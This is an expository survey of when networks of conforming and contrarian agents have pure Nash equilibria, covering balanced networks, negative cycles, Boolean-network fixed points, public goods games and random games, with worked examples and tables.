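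This procedure finds the equilibrium with the most agents at +1. It never removes anyone from the group of agents who play +1 in any other equilibrium. While the whole group is still at +1, each member has at least as much support as in that equilibrium, so none gains by being the first to leave. Starting with everyone at −1 and letting agents join gives the equilibrium with the fewest agents at +1. If the two procedures reach the same equilibrium, as they do for the four users, the game has only one pure equilibrium.

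Economists call games like these supermodular. In a two-action supermodular game, +1 never becomes less attractive when another agent moves to +1. Vanelli and colleagues show that the two-action model has this property exactly when no weight is negative.

This result could not have been proved with a potential function, which must rise with every improving switch. Suppose three conformers stand in a ring and each cares only about the one before it. If they start at (+1, −1, −1), agent 2 gains by copying agent 1, which gives (+1, +1, −1). Agent 1 then gains by copying agent 3, which gives (−1, +1, −1). This is the starting pattern moved one place around the ring, so the agents can keep making improving switches forever, and no potential function exists. The ring still has two equilibria, in which all three agree. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019)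 proves that with two actions, a suitable order of improving switches leads to an equilibrium from any starting point.

Positive influence no longer guarantees a stable outcome if agents have different actions to choose from. Apt and colleagues give an example with three agents in a one-way ring and three colours as the actions.

| Agent | Available colours | Favourite | Wants to match |
|---|---|---|---|
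| 1 | a, b | a | Agent 3 |
| 2 | a, c | c | Agent 1 |
| 3 | b, c | b | Agent 2 |

Each agent prefers matching its neighbour to playing its favourite colour, and plays its favourite only if it cannot match. If agent 1 plays a, agent 2 matches it. Agent 3 cannot play a, so it plays its favourite, b, and agent 1 then wants to switch to b. If agent 1 plays b, agent 2 cannot match it and plays c instead. Agent 3 then matches agent 2, and agent 1, which cannot play c, wants to return to a. No combination of colours is therefore an equilibrium, even though no agent ever gains from differing from a neighbour.

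### Balanced networks

A balanced network always has a stable outcome, even if some influence is negative. A network is balanced if its agents split into two camps so that any influence within a camp is positive and any influence between the camps is negative. As in Neary's proof for bipartite networks, we can swap the names of the two actions for everyone in one camp, which leaves no negative influence.

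Let σᵢ be +1 for agents in the first camp and −1 for agents in the second. The new actions are σᵢxᵢ, the new biases are σᵢhᵢ and the new weights are σᵢσⱼwᵢⱼ. Each agent's payoff is the same as before, because every σ appears twice and σ² = 1. All the new weights are positive or zero, so the dropping-out procedure finds an equilibrium, and swapping the names back gives an equilibrium of the original game.

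Vanelli and colleagues give an example that contains these four agents. Each row shows the weights that one agent places on the others.

| | On 1 | On 2 | On 3 | On 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | −2 | | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | −1 | 1 | | −2 |
| Agent 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | |

Agents 1 and 4 form one camp and agents 2 and 3 the other. The network is not mutual, since agent 3 cares about agent 1 but not vice versa. With no biases, there is an equilibrium in which agents 1 and 4 play +1 and agents 2 and 3 play −1. Biases can split a camp. If agent 3 has a bias of 5, it outweighs the total influence of 4 pulling agent 3 towards −1, so agent 3 plays +1 while the other three keep their actions.

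We can test whether a network is balanced by putting any agent in the first camp and following the links from it, ignoring their direction. Each positive link leads to an agent in the same camp, and each negative link leads to one in the other camp. The network fails the test if some agent would have to be in both camps, which happens when a loop contains an odd number of negative links. The triangle of contrarians fails because it has three negative links, so its equilibria depend on mutual influence. Contrarians on a bipartite network always pass because each side forms a camp.

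### Influence without loops

If influence never runs in a loop, a stable outcome always exists, because the agents can choose one after another. At least one agent has nobody influencing it, since otherwise we could trace influence backwards forever, which in a finite network means going round a loop. This agent picks its favourite action. Each later agent is influenced only by agents that have already chosen, and it picks a best response to their actions. Later choices don't affect the agents who chose earlier, so once everyone has chosen, every agent is playing a best response.

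Bayer and colleagues give the example of cities along a river, where each city's spending on clean water affects only the cities downstream. The city furthest upstream decides first, and the others follow in order. The argument works for influences of any sign and size and any finite number of actions, even when payoffs are not pairwise. For conformers on such networks, Apt and colleagues prove the stronger result that no group of agents can all benefit by leaving an equilibrium together.

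A link that runs both ways is a loop of two agents, so this condition excludes every mutual link. It allows a conformer to care about a contrarian who ignores the conformer. The contrarian then plays either action, and the conformer copies that action.

Agents can also settle in groups. Suppose a network divides into groups, with loops of influence inside them but none between them. The first group to settle reaches an equilibrium among its own members. Its actions are then fixed, so they only add to or subtract from the biases of the next group's members. If every group is mutual, balanced or free of negative influence, each has an equilibrium whatever those biases are, and together these equilibria form an equilibrium of the whole network. This holds, for instance, when a group of equally influential contrarians responds to a group of conformers who ignore them.

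Even this combination leaves out one kind of link, in which one agent wants to match the other but the other wants to differ from it. The two weights have opposite signs, so the link cannot be mutual, even after rescaling, and cannot belong to a balanced network. The two agents must also be in the same group, because each influences the other. A network with such a link can still have an equilibrium, as in the example of the contrarian *c* and the conformer *a* when *a* had other conformers as neighbours.

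## Which networks can leave agents without a stable outcome?

Vanelli and colleagues prove that three contrarians in a ring have no pure equilibrium if each cares only about the agent before it and none has a bias. In a pure equilibrium, each agent would have to differ from the one before it, so x₂ = −x₁ and x₃ = −x₂ = x₁. Agent 1 would also have to differ from agent 3, so x₁ = −x₃ = −x₁, which is impossible because x₁ is either +1 or −1.

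The same calculation works for any ring in which each agent heeds only its predecessor. Let sᵢ be +1 if agent i wants to match its predecessor and −1 if it wants to differ. In equilibrium, xᵢ = sᵢxᵢ₋₁ for every agent, and going once around the ring gives

x₁ = s₁s₂⋯sₙ x₁

If the number of negative influences is even, the product is +1. We can then choose either action for agent 1 and work out everyone else's, so the ring has exactly two pure equilibria, each the reverse of the other. If the number is odd, the product is −1 and there is no pure equilibrium. Matching pennies is the smallest odd case, with two agents and one negative influence. A ring of three has pure equilibria with zero or two contrarians, but none with one or three.

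| Contrarians | Conformers | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2, with all three agreeing |
| 1 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 2, with one agent against the other two |
| 3 | 0 | None |

An agent whose bias is at least as strong as the influence on it can keep its favourite action, as in matching pennies. The other agents then respond in order around the ring, so an odd ring has an equilibrium if it contains at least one such agent.

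### Known signs, unknown strengths

Most networks contain many loops that share agents. We may know who influences whom and whether each influence is positive or negative, but not how strong it is. A cycle is a loop that follows the direction of influence and visits no agent twice. It is negative if it contains an odd number of negative influences and positive if it contains an even number. In the two-action model, a pattern of signs guarantees a pure equilibrium, whatever the strengths and biases, if and only if it contains no negative cycle.

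To prove that such patterns guarantee an equilibrium, we put two agents in the same group if each can influence the other, directly or through other agents. All the agents on a loop belong to one group, so the groups can settle one after another. We then only need to show that each group has an equilibrium whatever its members' biases are.

A group without a negative cycle is balanced, so it has an equilibrium for any biases. To prove balance, we pick an agent r and define the sign of a route of influence as the product of the signs of its links. All routes from r to another agent v have the same sign. If we follow any of them and return to r by a fixed path, the round trip breaks up into positive cycles, so the route must have the same sign as the path back. We put v in the first camp if this sign is positive and in the second if it is negative. If u influences v, adding that link to a route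 from r to u gives a route from r to v. The link is therefore positive if u and v are in the same camp and negative if they are not, as balance requires.

An equilibrium can exist even if the network as a whole is not balanced. Suppose agent 1 influences agents 2 and 3 positively, and agent 2 influences agent 3 negatively. This network is not balanced, because no division of the agents into two camps fits all three signs. But no agent's influence leads back to itself, even through other agents, so each agent is its own group and an equilibrium exists.

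The other half of the theorem concerns patterns that contain a negative cycle. For any such pattern, we can choose strengths and biases that rule out a pure equilibrium. We set all biases to zero and give every link off the cycle a strength of 1. We then make each link on the cycle stronger than all the other influences on the same agent combined. If an agent on the cycle has four other influences, a strength of 5 is enough. Each agent on the cycle now responds only to its predecessor, so the cycle acts as a ring with an odd number of negative influences, and the network has no pure equilibrium. Small changes to the strengths do not alter this, because each link on the cycle still outweighs the other influences combined.

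### The same result in gene networks

Biologists encountered the same problem when studying genes that switch one another on and off. They often model the genes as a Boolean network, in which each component is either 0 or 1 and a rule determines its next state from the states of the components that influence it. A fixed point is a state that all the rules leave unchanged. If agents are never indifferent, their best responses are rules of this kind, and the pure equilibria of the game are the fixed points of the network.

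The biologist René Thomas suggested that a system needs a positive cycle to have several stable states and a negative cycle to keep oscillating. Richard's *Positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* (2018), a review in Thomas's memory, also credits him with the model in which genes update one at a time, much as agents do in best-response dynamics.

Richard (2013), in *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks*, gives exact versions of both ideas. A Boolean network has at most one fixed point if it has no positive cycle, and at least one if it has no negative cycle. The second result extends the guarantee for agents with weighted influences to agents with any two-action response rule. Both results follow from a 2008 theorem by Julio Aracena about networks in which influence can travel from every component to every other. Such a network has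 at least two fixed points if it has no negative cycle, and none if it has no positive cycle. Together, Richard's two results imply François Robert's 1980 theorem that a network without cycles has exactly one fixed point.

The guarantee extends to more than two actions if they lie on a scale, such as working 0, 1, 2 or 3 days a week. *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations* (2009) proves that a fixed point exists for any finite scale of whole numbers if the network has no negative cycle.

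When actions have no order, as with colours, wanting to match another agent can still produce a negative influence. In the earlier ring of three agents with different available colours, everyone wanted to match the agent before them, yet there was no equilibrium. Each agent had only two colours available, so we can translate the game into the two-action model. We write +1 for colour a for agents 1 and 2 and for colour b for agent 3, and −1 for each agent's other colour. Agent 2 plays a when agent 1 does, and agent 3 plays b when agent 2 plays a, so both influences are positive. But when agent 3 plays b, which is +1 for agent 3, agent 1 also plays b, which is −1 for agent 1. This influence is negative, so the ring is a negative cycle. If matching is worth 2 and playing one's favourite colour is worth 1, the translated weights are ½, ½ and −½, and all three biases are zero.

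A network can lack a stable outcome even when all links count equally and no agent has a built-in favourite colour. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) gives an example with nine agents. Three agents copy those in the ring, which doubles the influence of each agent they copy. Three more agents each have only one colour available, which gives an agent in the ring a reason to favour that colour.

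### Why a negative cycle does not always prevent an equilibrium

Three contrarians who influence each other equally always have a pure equilibrium, although their triangle contains two negative cycles, one in each direction. These cycles can prevent an equilibrium only if the influences along one of them outweigh the others. If the agents have no biases and weight their neighbours unequally, each plays the opposite of the neighbour it gives more weight (the one it favours). Each agent can favour either neighbour, so there are eight cases. In two of them, the favoured influences form a cycle around the triangle, and there is no equilibrium. In the other six, two agents favour each other. There is an equilibrium in which those two play opposite actions and the third plays the opposite of whichever one it favours.

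A slight imbalance can remove the equilibrium. For example, three agents in a ring have no equilibrium if each gives a weight of −1.01 to the agent before it and −1 to the agent after it. As in other nearly mutual networks, the agents can still come close to one. If agents 1 and 3 play +1 and agent 2 plays −1, only agent 1 wants to switch, and it would gain just 0.02. A bias of 0.01 towards +1 would be enough to make it stay.

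An equilibrium is impossible if the network has no positive cycle, every agent has someone influencing it, and no agent's bias is as strong as all the influences on it combined. In any equilibrium, at least one influence on each agent must favour the action it plays, because its bias cannot outweigh them all. Since the network is finite, following these favourable influences back from agent to agent must eventually form a loop. An influence on this loop is negative exactly when the two agents it joins play different actions. The action must return to its starting value after a full circuit, so the number of negative influences is even and the loop is a positive cycle, which contradicts the first condition.

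This argument applies to the one-way ring of contrarians, whose only cycle is negative, but not to the mutual triangle, where each pair of contrarians forms a positive cycle of two negative influences.

Some networks with a negative cycle always have an equilibrium if we require every influence to matter, meaning that it changes the agent's choice in at least one situation. Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1 and agent 3 copies agent 2. Agent 1 has a bias of h and wants to match agent 2 with strength a and to differ from agent 3 with strength b. The cycle through all three agents is negative, and the cycle between agents 1 and 2 is positive. Because of the copying, all three must agree in any equilibrium. Agreement on +1 is an equilibrium if h + a − b ≥ 0, and agreement on −1 is one if h − a + b ≤ 0. Both conditions fail exactly when b > a + |h|. Agent 3 then outweighs agent 2 and the bias together,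 so agent 2 never affects agent 1's choice. Requiring agent 2's influence to matter rules out this case and so guarantees an equilibrium.

*Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* (Richard, 2015) proves a general version for networks in which influence can travel from every component to every other. If such a network has exactly one negative cycle and at least one positive cycle, and every influence matters, it has a fixed point. The sign-pattern theorem gives an exact condition only because it lets us choose strengths that make some influences irrelevant. When every influence must matter, there is no comparably simple test. *Complexity of fixed point counting problems in Boolean Networks* (Bridoux, Durbec and colleagues, 2020) proves that no efficient algorithm can decide, for every sign pattern, whether there is a set of rules in which every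 influence matters and no fixed point exists.

The influences that make up a negative cycle might also never all matter at once, because in every outcome something else overrides at least one of them. Richard and Ruet (2012), in *From kernels in directed graphs to fixed points and negative cycles*, asked whether a fixed point must exist if this is true of every negative cycle. *Negative local feedbacks in Boolean networks* (2015) gives counterexamples in which each component is 1 only if all its positive influences are 1 and all its negative ones are 0.

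### What the links alone can tell us

If we know who influences whom but not whether each influence is positive or negative, we can be sure that an equilibrium exists only if the network has no loops. A network with a loop might have no equilibrium, because exactly one of the loop's influences could be negative and the loop's links could outweigh all other influences on its agents. No pattern of links rules out an equilibrium, because all the influences might be positive.

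Bridoux, Gadouleau and colleagues (2026), in *Period Piece*, note that both statements hold even if every influence must matter. The three-agent example with copying shows how knowing the sign of an influence can make a difference. When agent 1 wanted to match agent 2 and differ from agent 3, there was always an equilibrium as long as both influences mattered. Suppose agent 1 instead plays −1 only if both of the others play +1. Both influences still matter, but agent 1 now opposes the other two whenever they agree. Since they copy its action, directly or indirectly, there is no equilibrium.

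If we know that all the agents are contrarians, but not how strongly they influence each other, the network can leave them without a stable outcome exactly when influence runs in a loop with an odd number of agents. If every link runs both ways, such a loop exists exactly when the network is not bipartite, which gives Neary's condition.

### One-way public goods

In some games, such as public goods games, the signs are known and the strengths cannot vary freely. A public good is something that others can use once one agent provides it. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, point out that the benefit may run only one way. A city gains from clean air upwind but not downwind. Similarly, a driver can easily pick up a colleague who lives along the route to work, but the colleague would have to make a detour to return the favour.

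In their simplest game, each agent decides whether to make the effort of providing the good. One unit within reach is worth more than that effort, and further units add nothing, so an agent contributes exactly when nobody it benefits from does. In the two-action model, with +1 for contributing, every influence has weight −1, and an agent who benefits from k others has a bias of 1 − k. With three benefactors, the bias is −2, so the bracketed sum that decides the agent's choice is 1 if none of them contributes and −1 or less if any does.

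The contributors in a pure equilibrium form what graph theorists call a kernel. No member of a kernel benefits from another member, so no contributor could rely on someone else. Everyone outside the kernel benefits from at least one member and can rely on that member's contribution. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced kernels in 1944 in their theory of games. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correspondence between equilibria and kernels also holds when agents choose how much to contribute, if we consider only equilibria in which each agent gives either a fixed full amount or nothing.

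If three agents form a ring and each benefits only from the one before it, the biases are zero. The game is then the same as the one-way ring of contrarians, so the ring has no kernel.

Moses Richardson proved in 1946 that a network has a kernel if it contains no one-way cycle with an odd number of agents. The sign-pattern theorem gives the same result, because every influence here is negative, so a cycle is negative exactly when it has an odd number of agents. Conversely, Richard and Ruet show that for a family of Boolean networks with both positive and negative influences, the fixed points can be turned into kernels of a larger network. We replace each positive influence with two negative ones in a row by adding an intermediary who contributes exactly when the first agent does not.

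Odd cycles do not always prevent an equilibrium in this game, because the strengths are fixed. If agent 1 in the ring also benefits from agent 2, the cycle through all three agents remains, but agent 2 contributing alone is an equilibrium because agents 1 and 3 can both rely on agent 2. Huang and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Pierre Duchet that a kernel exists if every odd cycle has at least two links that run both ways.

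Huang and colleagues prove that making more links mutual can create equilibria but never destroys one. In an equilibrium, no two contributors are linked in either direction, so making links mutual cannot give a contributor someone to rely on. Those who don't contribute keep the benefactors they already had. If all links are mutual, we can always find an equilibrium by adding contributors who have no link to an existing one until no more can be added. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) finds that when sharing is limited, pure equilibria are also guaranteed to exist on mutual networks but not on one-way networks.

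An odd cycle can also determine whether an agent outside it contributes. Suppose agent 1 in the original one-way ring also benefits from an outsider. The outsider then contributes in every equilibrium, because the ring has no equilibrium without that contribution. When the outsider contributes, agent 1 relies on it, agent 2 contributes and agent 3 relies on agent 2.

Papadimitriou and Peng use this effect to build networks that represent logical formulas. Two agents who benefit from each other represent a variable. Exactly one of them contributes, and which one does determines whether the variable is true or false. A chain of agents carries that choice through the network. For each condition of the form "at least one of these three must be true", they add an agent who benefits from the three corresponding agents, and an outsider who benefits only from that agent. The outsider contributes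 exactly when at least one of the three does, and an odd cycle rules out any equilibrium in which the outsider doesn't contribute. The network has a pure equilibrium exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is therefore NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

They then let the value of the good depend on how many units are within an agent's reach, which changes what happens on the same one-way ring of three.

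| Value of extra units | When an agent contributes | Pure equilibrium on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: the first unit is worth no more than its price | Never as the only provider within reach | Nobody contributes |
| Steep: every unit is worth at least its price | Always | Everyone contributes |
| Only the first unit is worth its price | If none of its benefactors does | None |
| Alternating: the first, third, fifth and so on are worth their price | If an even number of its benefactors do | None |

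With flat or steep values, the equilibrium in the table exists on every network. With alternating values, an agent's response to one benefactor can reverse when another starts contributing, so one agent's influence on another has no fixed sign. Papadimitriou and Peng show that finding an equilibrium in this case means solving equations modulo 2, which a computer can do quickly. For every other pattern of values, they prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

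## Can a close-knit group of conformers keep a mixed population stable?

If a conformer and a contrarian influence each other, their link fits none of the conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium. A population with many such links can still have such an equilibrium if the conformers mostly influence each other.

The idea comes from research on how conventions spread. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) examines when a behaviour that starts in a finite group can spread through an infinite population whose members each respond to only a few others. A group can resist a new behaviour if its members respond mainly to one another. A group is r-cohesive if every member has at least a share r of its influence weight inside the group. Suppose a conformer has eight equally strong links, five of them to other members. Its share is 5/8, which is above a threshold of one half, so the three outsiders cannot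 outweigh the five members if those five agree. If only three links lead to members, the share is 3/8, and the five outsiders can outweigh them. A single member with a share below one half is enough to make the whole group miss that threshold.

Biases change how much support an agent needs. An agent's threshold is the share of its influence weight that must be on +1 to make it indifferent between the two actions. A conformer prefers +1 above its threshold, and a contrarian prefers +1 below it. Without a bias, the threshold is ½. A conformer with bias h and total influence weight w has a threshold of ½ − h/(2w), so a bias of 2 towards +1 lowers the threshold of the conformer with eight links to 3/8. It can stay at +1 with three links inside the group, but it needs five to stay at −1. In general, conformers with threshold r can agree on +1 if they are r-cohesive and on −1 if they are (1 − r)-cohesive.

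### Why cohesion guarantees an equilibrium

Arditti and colleagues prove that if every link is equally strong in both directions and the conformers are cohesive enough for one of the two actions, there is a pure equilibrium in which all the conformers play that action. The result first appeared in Vanelli's 2019 master's thesis, *On network games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that if the conformers are r-cohesive and all play +1, then +1 is a best response for each of them, whatever the contrarians do. Each conformer has at least a share r of its influence weight on other conformers, who all play +1, and any contrarian who also plays +1 only adds to the share on +1.

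The next step is to fix the conformers' actions, so that they only shift the contrarians' biases. For example, if links have weight −1, three conformer neighbours on +1 lower a contrarian's bias by 3. The contrarians, who influence each other mutually, then play a game among themselves that has a potential function and therefore a pure equilibrium. The first step ensures that no conformer wants to switch when the contrarians play this equilibrium. The same argument works with the conformers on −1, so an unbiased population has at least two equilibria.

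The full game has no exact potential because of the links between the two types, so the proof splits it into two games that each have one.

In Vanelli's example, ten unbiased conformers are all linked to each other, so each has nine links inside the group. If nine contrarians join, every conformer still has at least half its links inside the group, whatever the pattern of the contrarians' links. With a tenth contrarian, the guarantee fails if any conformer is linked to all ten.

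*Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* reaches the same result by treating the contrarians as a disturbance. When all the conformers agree, one who switched would lose twice its influence weight inside the group. The contrarians can reduce that loss by at most twice its weight outside the group. The agreement therefore survives whatever the contrarians do if each conformer has at least as much weight inside the group as outside it. The paper also shows that in a population of only unbiased conformers, full agreement withstands payoff changes at least as large as any other equilibrium can.

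### Equilibria without cohesion

Cohesion among the conformers is sufficient for an equilibrium to exist, but not necessary. In the earlier comparison of three networks with one contrarian and five conformers, the second had an equilibrium although its conformers were not cohesive. According to Vanelli, a network with a single contrarian, no biases and equal two-way links has an equilibrium if and only if at most half of the contrarian's neighbours are conformers with no other neighbour.

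These dependent conformers always copy the contrarian. If they make up more than half of the contrarian's neighbours, it always wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium. Otherwise, there is an equilibrium in which the contrarian and its dependents play −1 and everyone else plays +1. Each of the other conformers has at most one neighbour on −1, the contrarian, and at least one on +1, so it has no reason to switch. Neither does the contrarian, because it differs from at least half of its neighbours. If the contrarian has ten neighbours, an equilibrium exists with up to five dependents, even though a single dependent makes the conformers fail the cohesion test.

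Contrarians can also keep a mixed population stable. Cao and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the contrarians divide into two groups playing opposite actions and each contrarian has enough neighbours in the other group. Without biases, half of its neighbours is enough. The contrarians then have no reason to switch, whatever the conformers do, and the remaining game among the conformers has an equilibrium. For example, suppose four contrarians form a ring and each has one conformer attached. If the contrarians alternate actions around the ring, each differs from two neighbours and matches at most one, while each conformer copies its contrarian. This is a strict equilibrium, although no two conformers are linked. Stubborn agents can help whether the stability comes from conformers or contrarians, since a neighbour who always plays the required action counts towards the share an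 agent needs.

### Signed and one-way networks

In their 2025 paper, Vanelli and colleagues extend the theorem to networks in which influence can run one way and the same agent can want to match some neighbours and differ from others. They divide the agents into a core and outsiders. In the simplest case, no influence within the core is negative, and the core can agree on action a, either +1 or −1, if every member i satisfies

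(weight i places on the core) + a·hᵢ ≥ (weight i places on outsiders)

Here hᵢ is the member's bias, and weights are taken in absolute value because an outsider might influence the member in either direction. The test depends only on the influences on core members, so the core's influence on outsiders can have any strength.

The outsiders must also have an equilibrium among themselves once the core's actions are fixed. They always do if they form a mutual or balanced network, but a cohesive core cannot make up for the lack of one. If three contrarians in a one-way ring ignore everyone else, no equilibrium exists, however many conformers agree.

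The core need not include every conformer, which explains why the second of the three networks has an equilibrium where agent 6 sides with the contrarian. The other four conformers form a cohesive core, and once they play +1, the contrarian can play −1 and agent 6 can copy the contrarian.

The core can also be balanced, with two camps that take opposite actions. Vanelli and colleagues place the four agents from the earlier balanced example in a larger network with two outsiders. The four agents place weights of 4, 3, 4 and 3 on each other and a weight of only 1 each on the outsiders. Without biases, an equilibrium therefore exists in which the two camps stay opposed, even though the whole network is not balanced.

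### Seven conformers who never agree

Cohesion guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but the agents may never reach it. In the earlier eight-agent example from Vanelli and colleagues, the seven conformers can stay split forever. No agent has a bias, and agent 8, the contrarian, opposes the other seven in both equilibria. Agents 1, 2 and 3 respond only to each other, and so do agents 5, 6 and 7. If the two trios start on opposite actions, no member of either ever has a reason to switch.

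Suppose agent 4 gives equal weight to one member of each trio and to agent 8, the contrarian, which responds only to agent 4. If the trios agree, they outweigh agent 8, and agent 4 adopts their action. If the trios disagree, their influences on agent 4 cancel out, and agents 4 and 8 play matching pennies forever. The group of conformers is cohesive in both cases, because two of agent 4's three links are inside it.

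The trap can occur even when every link is mutual. In a ten-agent example from Arditti and colleagues, two groups of four conformers start on opposite actions, and the network never reaches an equilibrium.

### Indecomposable groups

Both traps require the conformers to split into two opposed groups that can each keep playing their action. A set of conformers is indecomposable if no such split is possible. That is, however we divide them into a group playing +1 and a group playing −1, at least one conformer prefers to switch even if all its contrarian neighbours play its current action. Without biases, this means that the conformer's links to the opposing group outweigh its links to its own group and to the contrarians combined.

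Suppose seven conformers are all linked to each other and each has one contrarian neighbour. In any division, the smaller group has at most three members. Each of them has at most two fellow members and a contrarian on its side, against at least four conformers on the other, so it wants to switch. The seven are therefore indecomposable. Eight conformers linked in the same way are not, because they can divide into two groups of four. Each conformer could then have four neighbours on its side, including its contrarian, and four on the other, so it would have no reason to switch. Cohesion is much less demanding, since it would allow each of the eight to have seven contrarian neighbours. It is also easier to check, because we can test it one conformer at a time, while a direct test of indecomposability for 30 conformers would require checking more than 500 million divisions.

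Arditti and colleagues prove that if the conformers are cohesive and indecomposable and each link is equally strong in both directions, best responses can lead from any starting point to an equilibrium in which the conformers agree. First, the contrarians keep their actions fixed while the conformers revise theirs. The conformers' game has a potential, so they can reach an equilibrium of that game, and indecomposability means that they must all agree there. The contrarians then revise their actions until they settle too.

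If the thresholds are not ½, the conformers may be cohesive enough to sustain only one of the two actions, and they may have agreed on the other. They might then want to switch after the contrarians have moved. If so, indecomposability lets them all reach the action they can sustain, and the contrarians then settle again. Agents who revise one at a time in random order will eventually follow such a path.

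Indecomposability is an exact test of whether conformers are sure to agree when the outside influence on them can vary freely within known limits. In *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) study conformers who revise at random times while an outside source changes their biases. If the network is indecomposable for those limits, the conformers reach agreement with probability one, however the biases change. If it is not, some fixed set of biases within the limits can keep them divided forever. In a five-agent example, a push of 1 on agent 2 towards −1 and a push of 1 on agent 5 towards +1 can together hold agents 1, 2 and 3 on −1 and agents 4 and 5 on +1. Neither push alone can maintain a division, nor can pushes of up to 2 towards +1 on both agents.

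Contrarians have less power than such an outside source, because each plays only one action at a time and responds to the conformers. Indecomposability is therefore not necessary in a mixed population. In a triangle of two conformers and one contrarian, the test fails because the contrarian could support either conformer, but it cannot support both when they disagree. The conformer that differs from the contrarian then has two neighbours playing the other action, so it switches. The agents can therefore reach an equilibrium from any starting point.

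Conformers can also disagree with each other at equilibrium. Vanelli and colleagues give an eight-agent network whose core of four conformers is cohesive but not indecomposable. The core agrees in one equilibrium and splits two against two in another. The split equilibrium is strict, so agents who reach it never leave.

Their 2025 paper also covers whether agents stay at the equilibria they reach. If the core is indecomposable and strictly cohesive, and the outsiders influence each other mutually, the agents can reach a certain set of equilibria from any starting state and never leave that set. If the outsiders are only balanced, the agents can still reach an equilibrium, but an indifferent outsider may then switch and make another outsider want to switch too.

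### When everyone influences everyone

If every agent is linked to every other with equal weight, whether an equilibrium exists depends only on the number of agents of each type and the agents' thresholds. Vanelli counts the equilibria when every threshold is ½ and both types are present.

| Conformers | Contrarians | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | None |
| 4 | 6 | None |
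| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 |

If conformers outnumber contrarians, the conformers are cohesive and there are exactly two equilibria. In each, all the conformers choose one action and all the contrarians choose the other. If conformers don't outnumber contrarians, an equilibrium exists only when the total number of agents is odd.

With ten agents, each agent sees nine others, whose actions cannot be evenly split. In equilibrium, a conformer therefore plays +1 only if at least six agents do, including itself, and a contrarian plays +1 only if at most five do. The same holds for −1, so a conformer and a contrarian can never play the same action. All the conformers must play the same action, and there must be at least six of them.

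With eleven agents, each sees ten others, who can split evenly between the two actions. Five conformers and one contrarian can play +1 while the other five contrarians play −1. Each agent playing +1 then sees five others on each action and is indifferent. Any of the six contrarians can join the conformers, and the group can share either action, which gives the 12 equilibria in the table.

*On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact test for whether an equilibrium exists when thresholds vary. Let k be the number of agents who play +1 in an equilibrium. An agent on +1 sees k − 1 others on +1, and an agent on −1 sees k. If we express each threshold as a number of other agents, no conformer's threshold can lie strictly between k − 1 and k, because that conformer would want to switch from either action. Conformers with thresholds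 of k − 1 or less play +1, and the rest play −1. Contrarians with thresholds above k must play +1, those with thresholds below k − 1 must play −1, and the others can play either. An equilibrium exists if these rules allow exactly k agents to play +1. With n agents, there are only n + 1 values of k to check.

Differences in thresholds can create an equilibrium without any change to the links. Two conformers and two contrarians who are all linked have no equilibrium if every threshold is ½, or 1.5 of the three other agents. Suppose instead that one conformer has a threshold of 0.5 and the other 2.5, while the contrarians stay at 1.5. There is then an equilibrium in which the first conformer and one contrarian play +1, and the second conformer and the other contrarian play −1. Each agent on +1 sees one other on +1, and each agent on −1 sees two, so all four strictly prefer the action they are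 playing.

In an infinite population whose thresholds vary continuously, Vanelli and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists. Let α be the share of conformers and z the share of all agents on +1. If F(z) is the share of conformers with thresholds of at most z, and G(z) is the share of contrarians with thresholds above z, an equilibrium requires

z = αF(z) + (1 − α)G(z)

The right-hand side is continuous and lies between 0 and 1, so it must equal z for some value of z. If the thresholds of both types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, z = ½ is an equilibrium for any mix, with half of the conformers and half of the contrarians playing +1.

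## How likely is a stable outcome when preferences are random?

If we know nothing about the agents' preferences, we can draw them at random and calculate how often a given network has a pure equilibrium. In *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games*, Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011) did this for agents with two actions. They found that an equilibrium almost always exists when there are hardly any links, almost never when links are sparse, and about 63% of the time when links are plentiful.

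Every entry in an agent's payoff table is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. An agent with three neighbours faces eight combinations of their actions and has a single best response to each. Only these best responses affect whether an equilibrium exists, so drawing the payoffs amounts to tossing a fair coin for each combination. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, and it can vary from agent to agent.

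### One equilibrium on average

The expected number of pure equilibria is 1 on every network. In any given outcome, each agent is playing its best response with probability 1/2. The agents' payoff tables are independent, so all n agents are playing best responses with probability 1/2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ outcomes, so the expected number of equilibria is 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1.

This average is a poor guide to the chance of having at least one equilibrium. If there are no links, every agent has a favourite action, so there is always exactly one equilibrium. If two agents are linked only to each other, each ignores the other with probability ½, wants to match it with probability ¼ and wants to differ from it with probability ¼. If one wants to match and the other wants to differ, they play matching pennies, which has no equilibrium. This happens with probability 2 × ¼ × ¼ = 1/8. Also with probability 1/8,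 both want to match or both want to differ, and there are two equilibria. Otherwise there is one.

A network of twenty separate pairs has an equilibrium only if every pair has one, so the probability is (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. The average number of equilibria is still 1, because the few games that have any equilibria have about 14 on average.

### The two transitions

To see how the number of links matters, Daskalakis and colleagues also draw the network at random, using the Erdős–Rényi model. Each pair of the n agents is linked with probability p, independently of the other pairs, so an agent has about pn neighbours on average. When n is large, raising p from 0 to 1 changes the chance of an equilibrium twice.

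| Average number of neighbours | Chance of a pure equilibrium in a large network |
|---|---|
| At most c/n, for a constant c | At least e^(−c/2) |
| Far above 1/n, but below ½ ln n by a growing margin | Tends to 0 |
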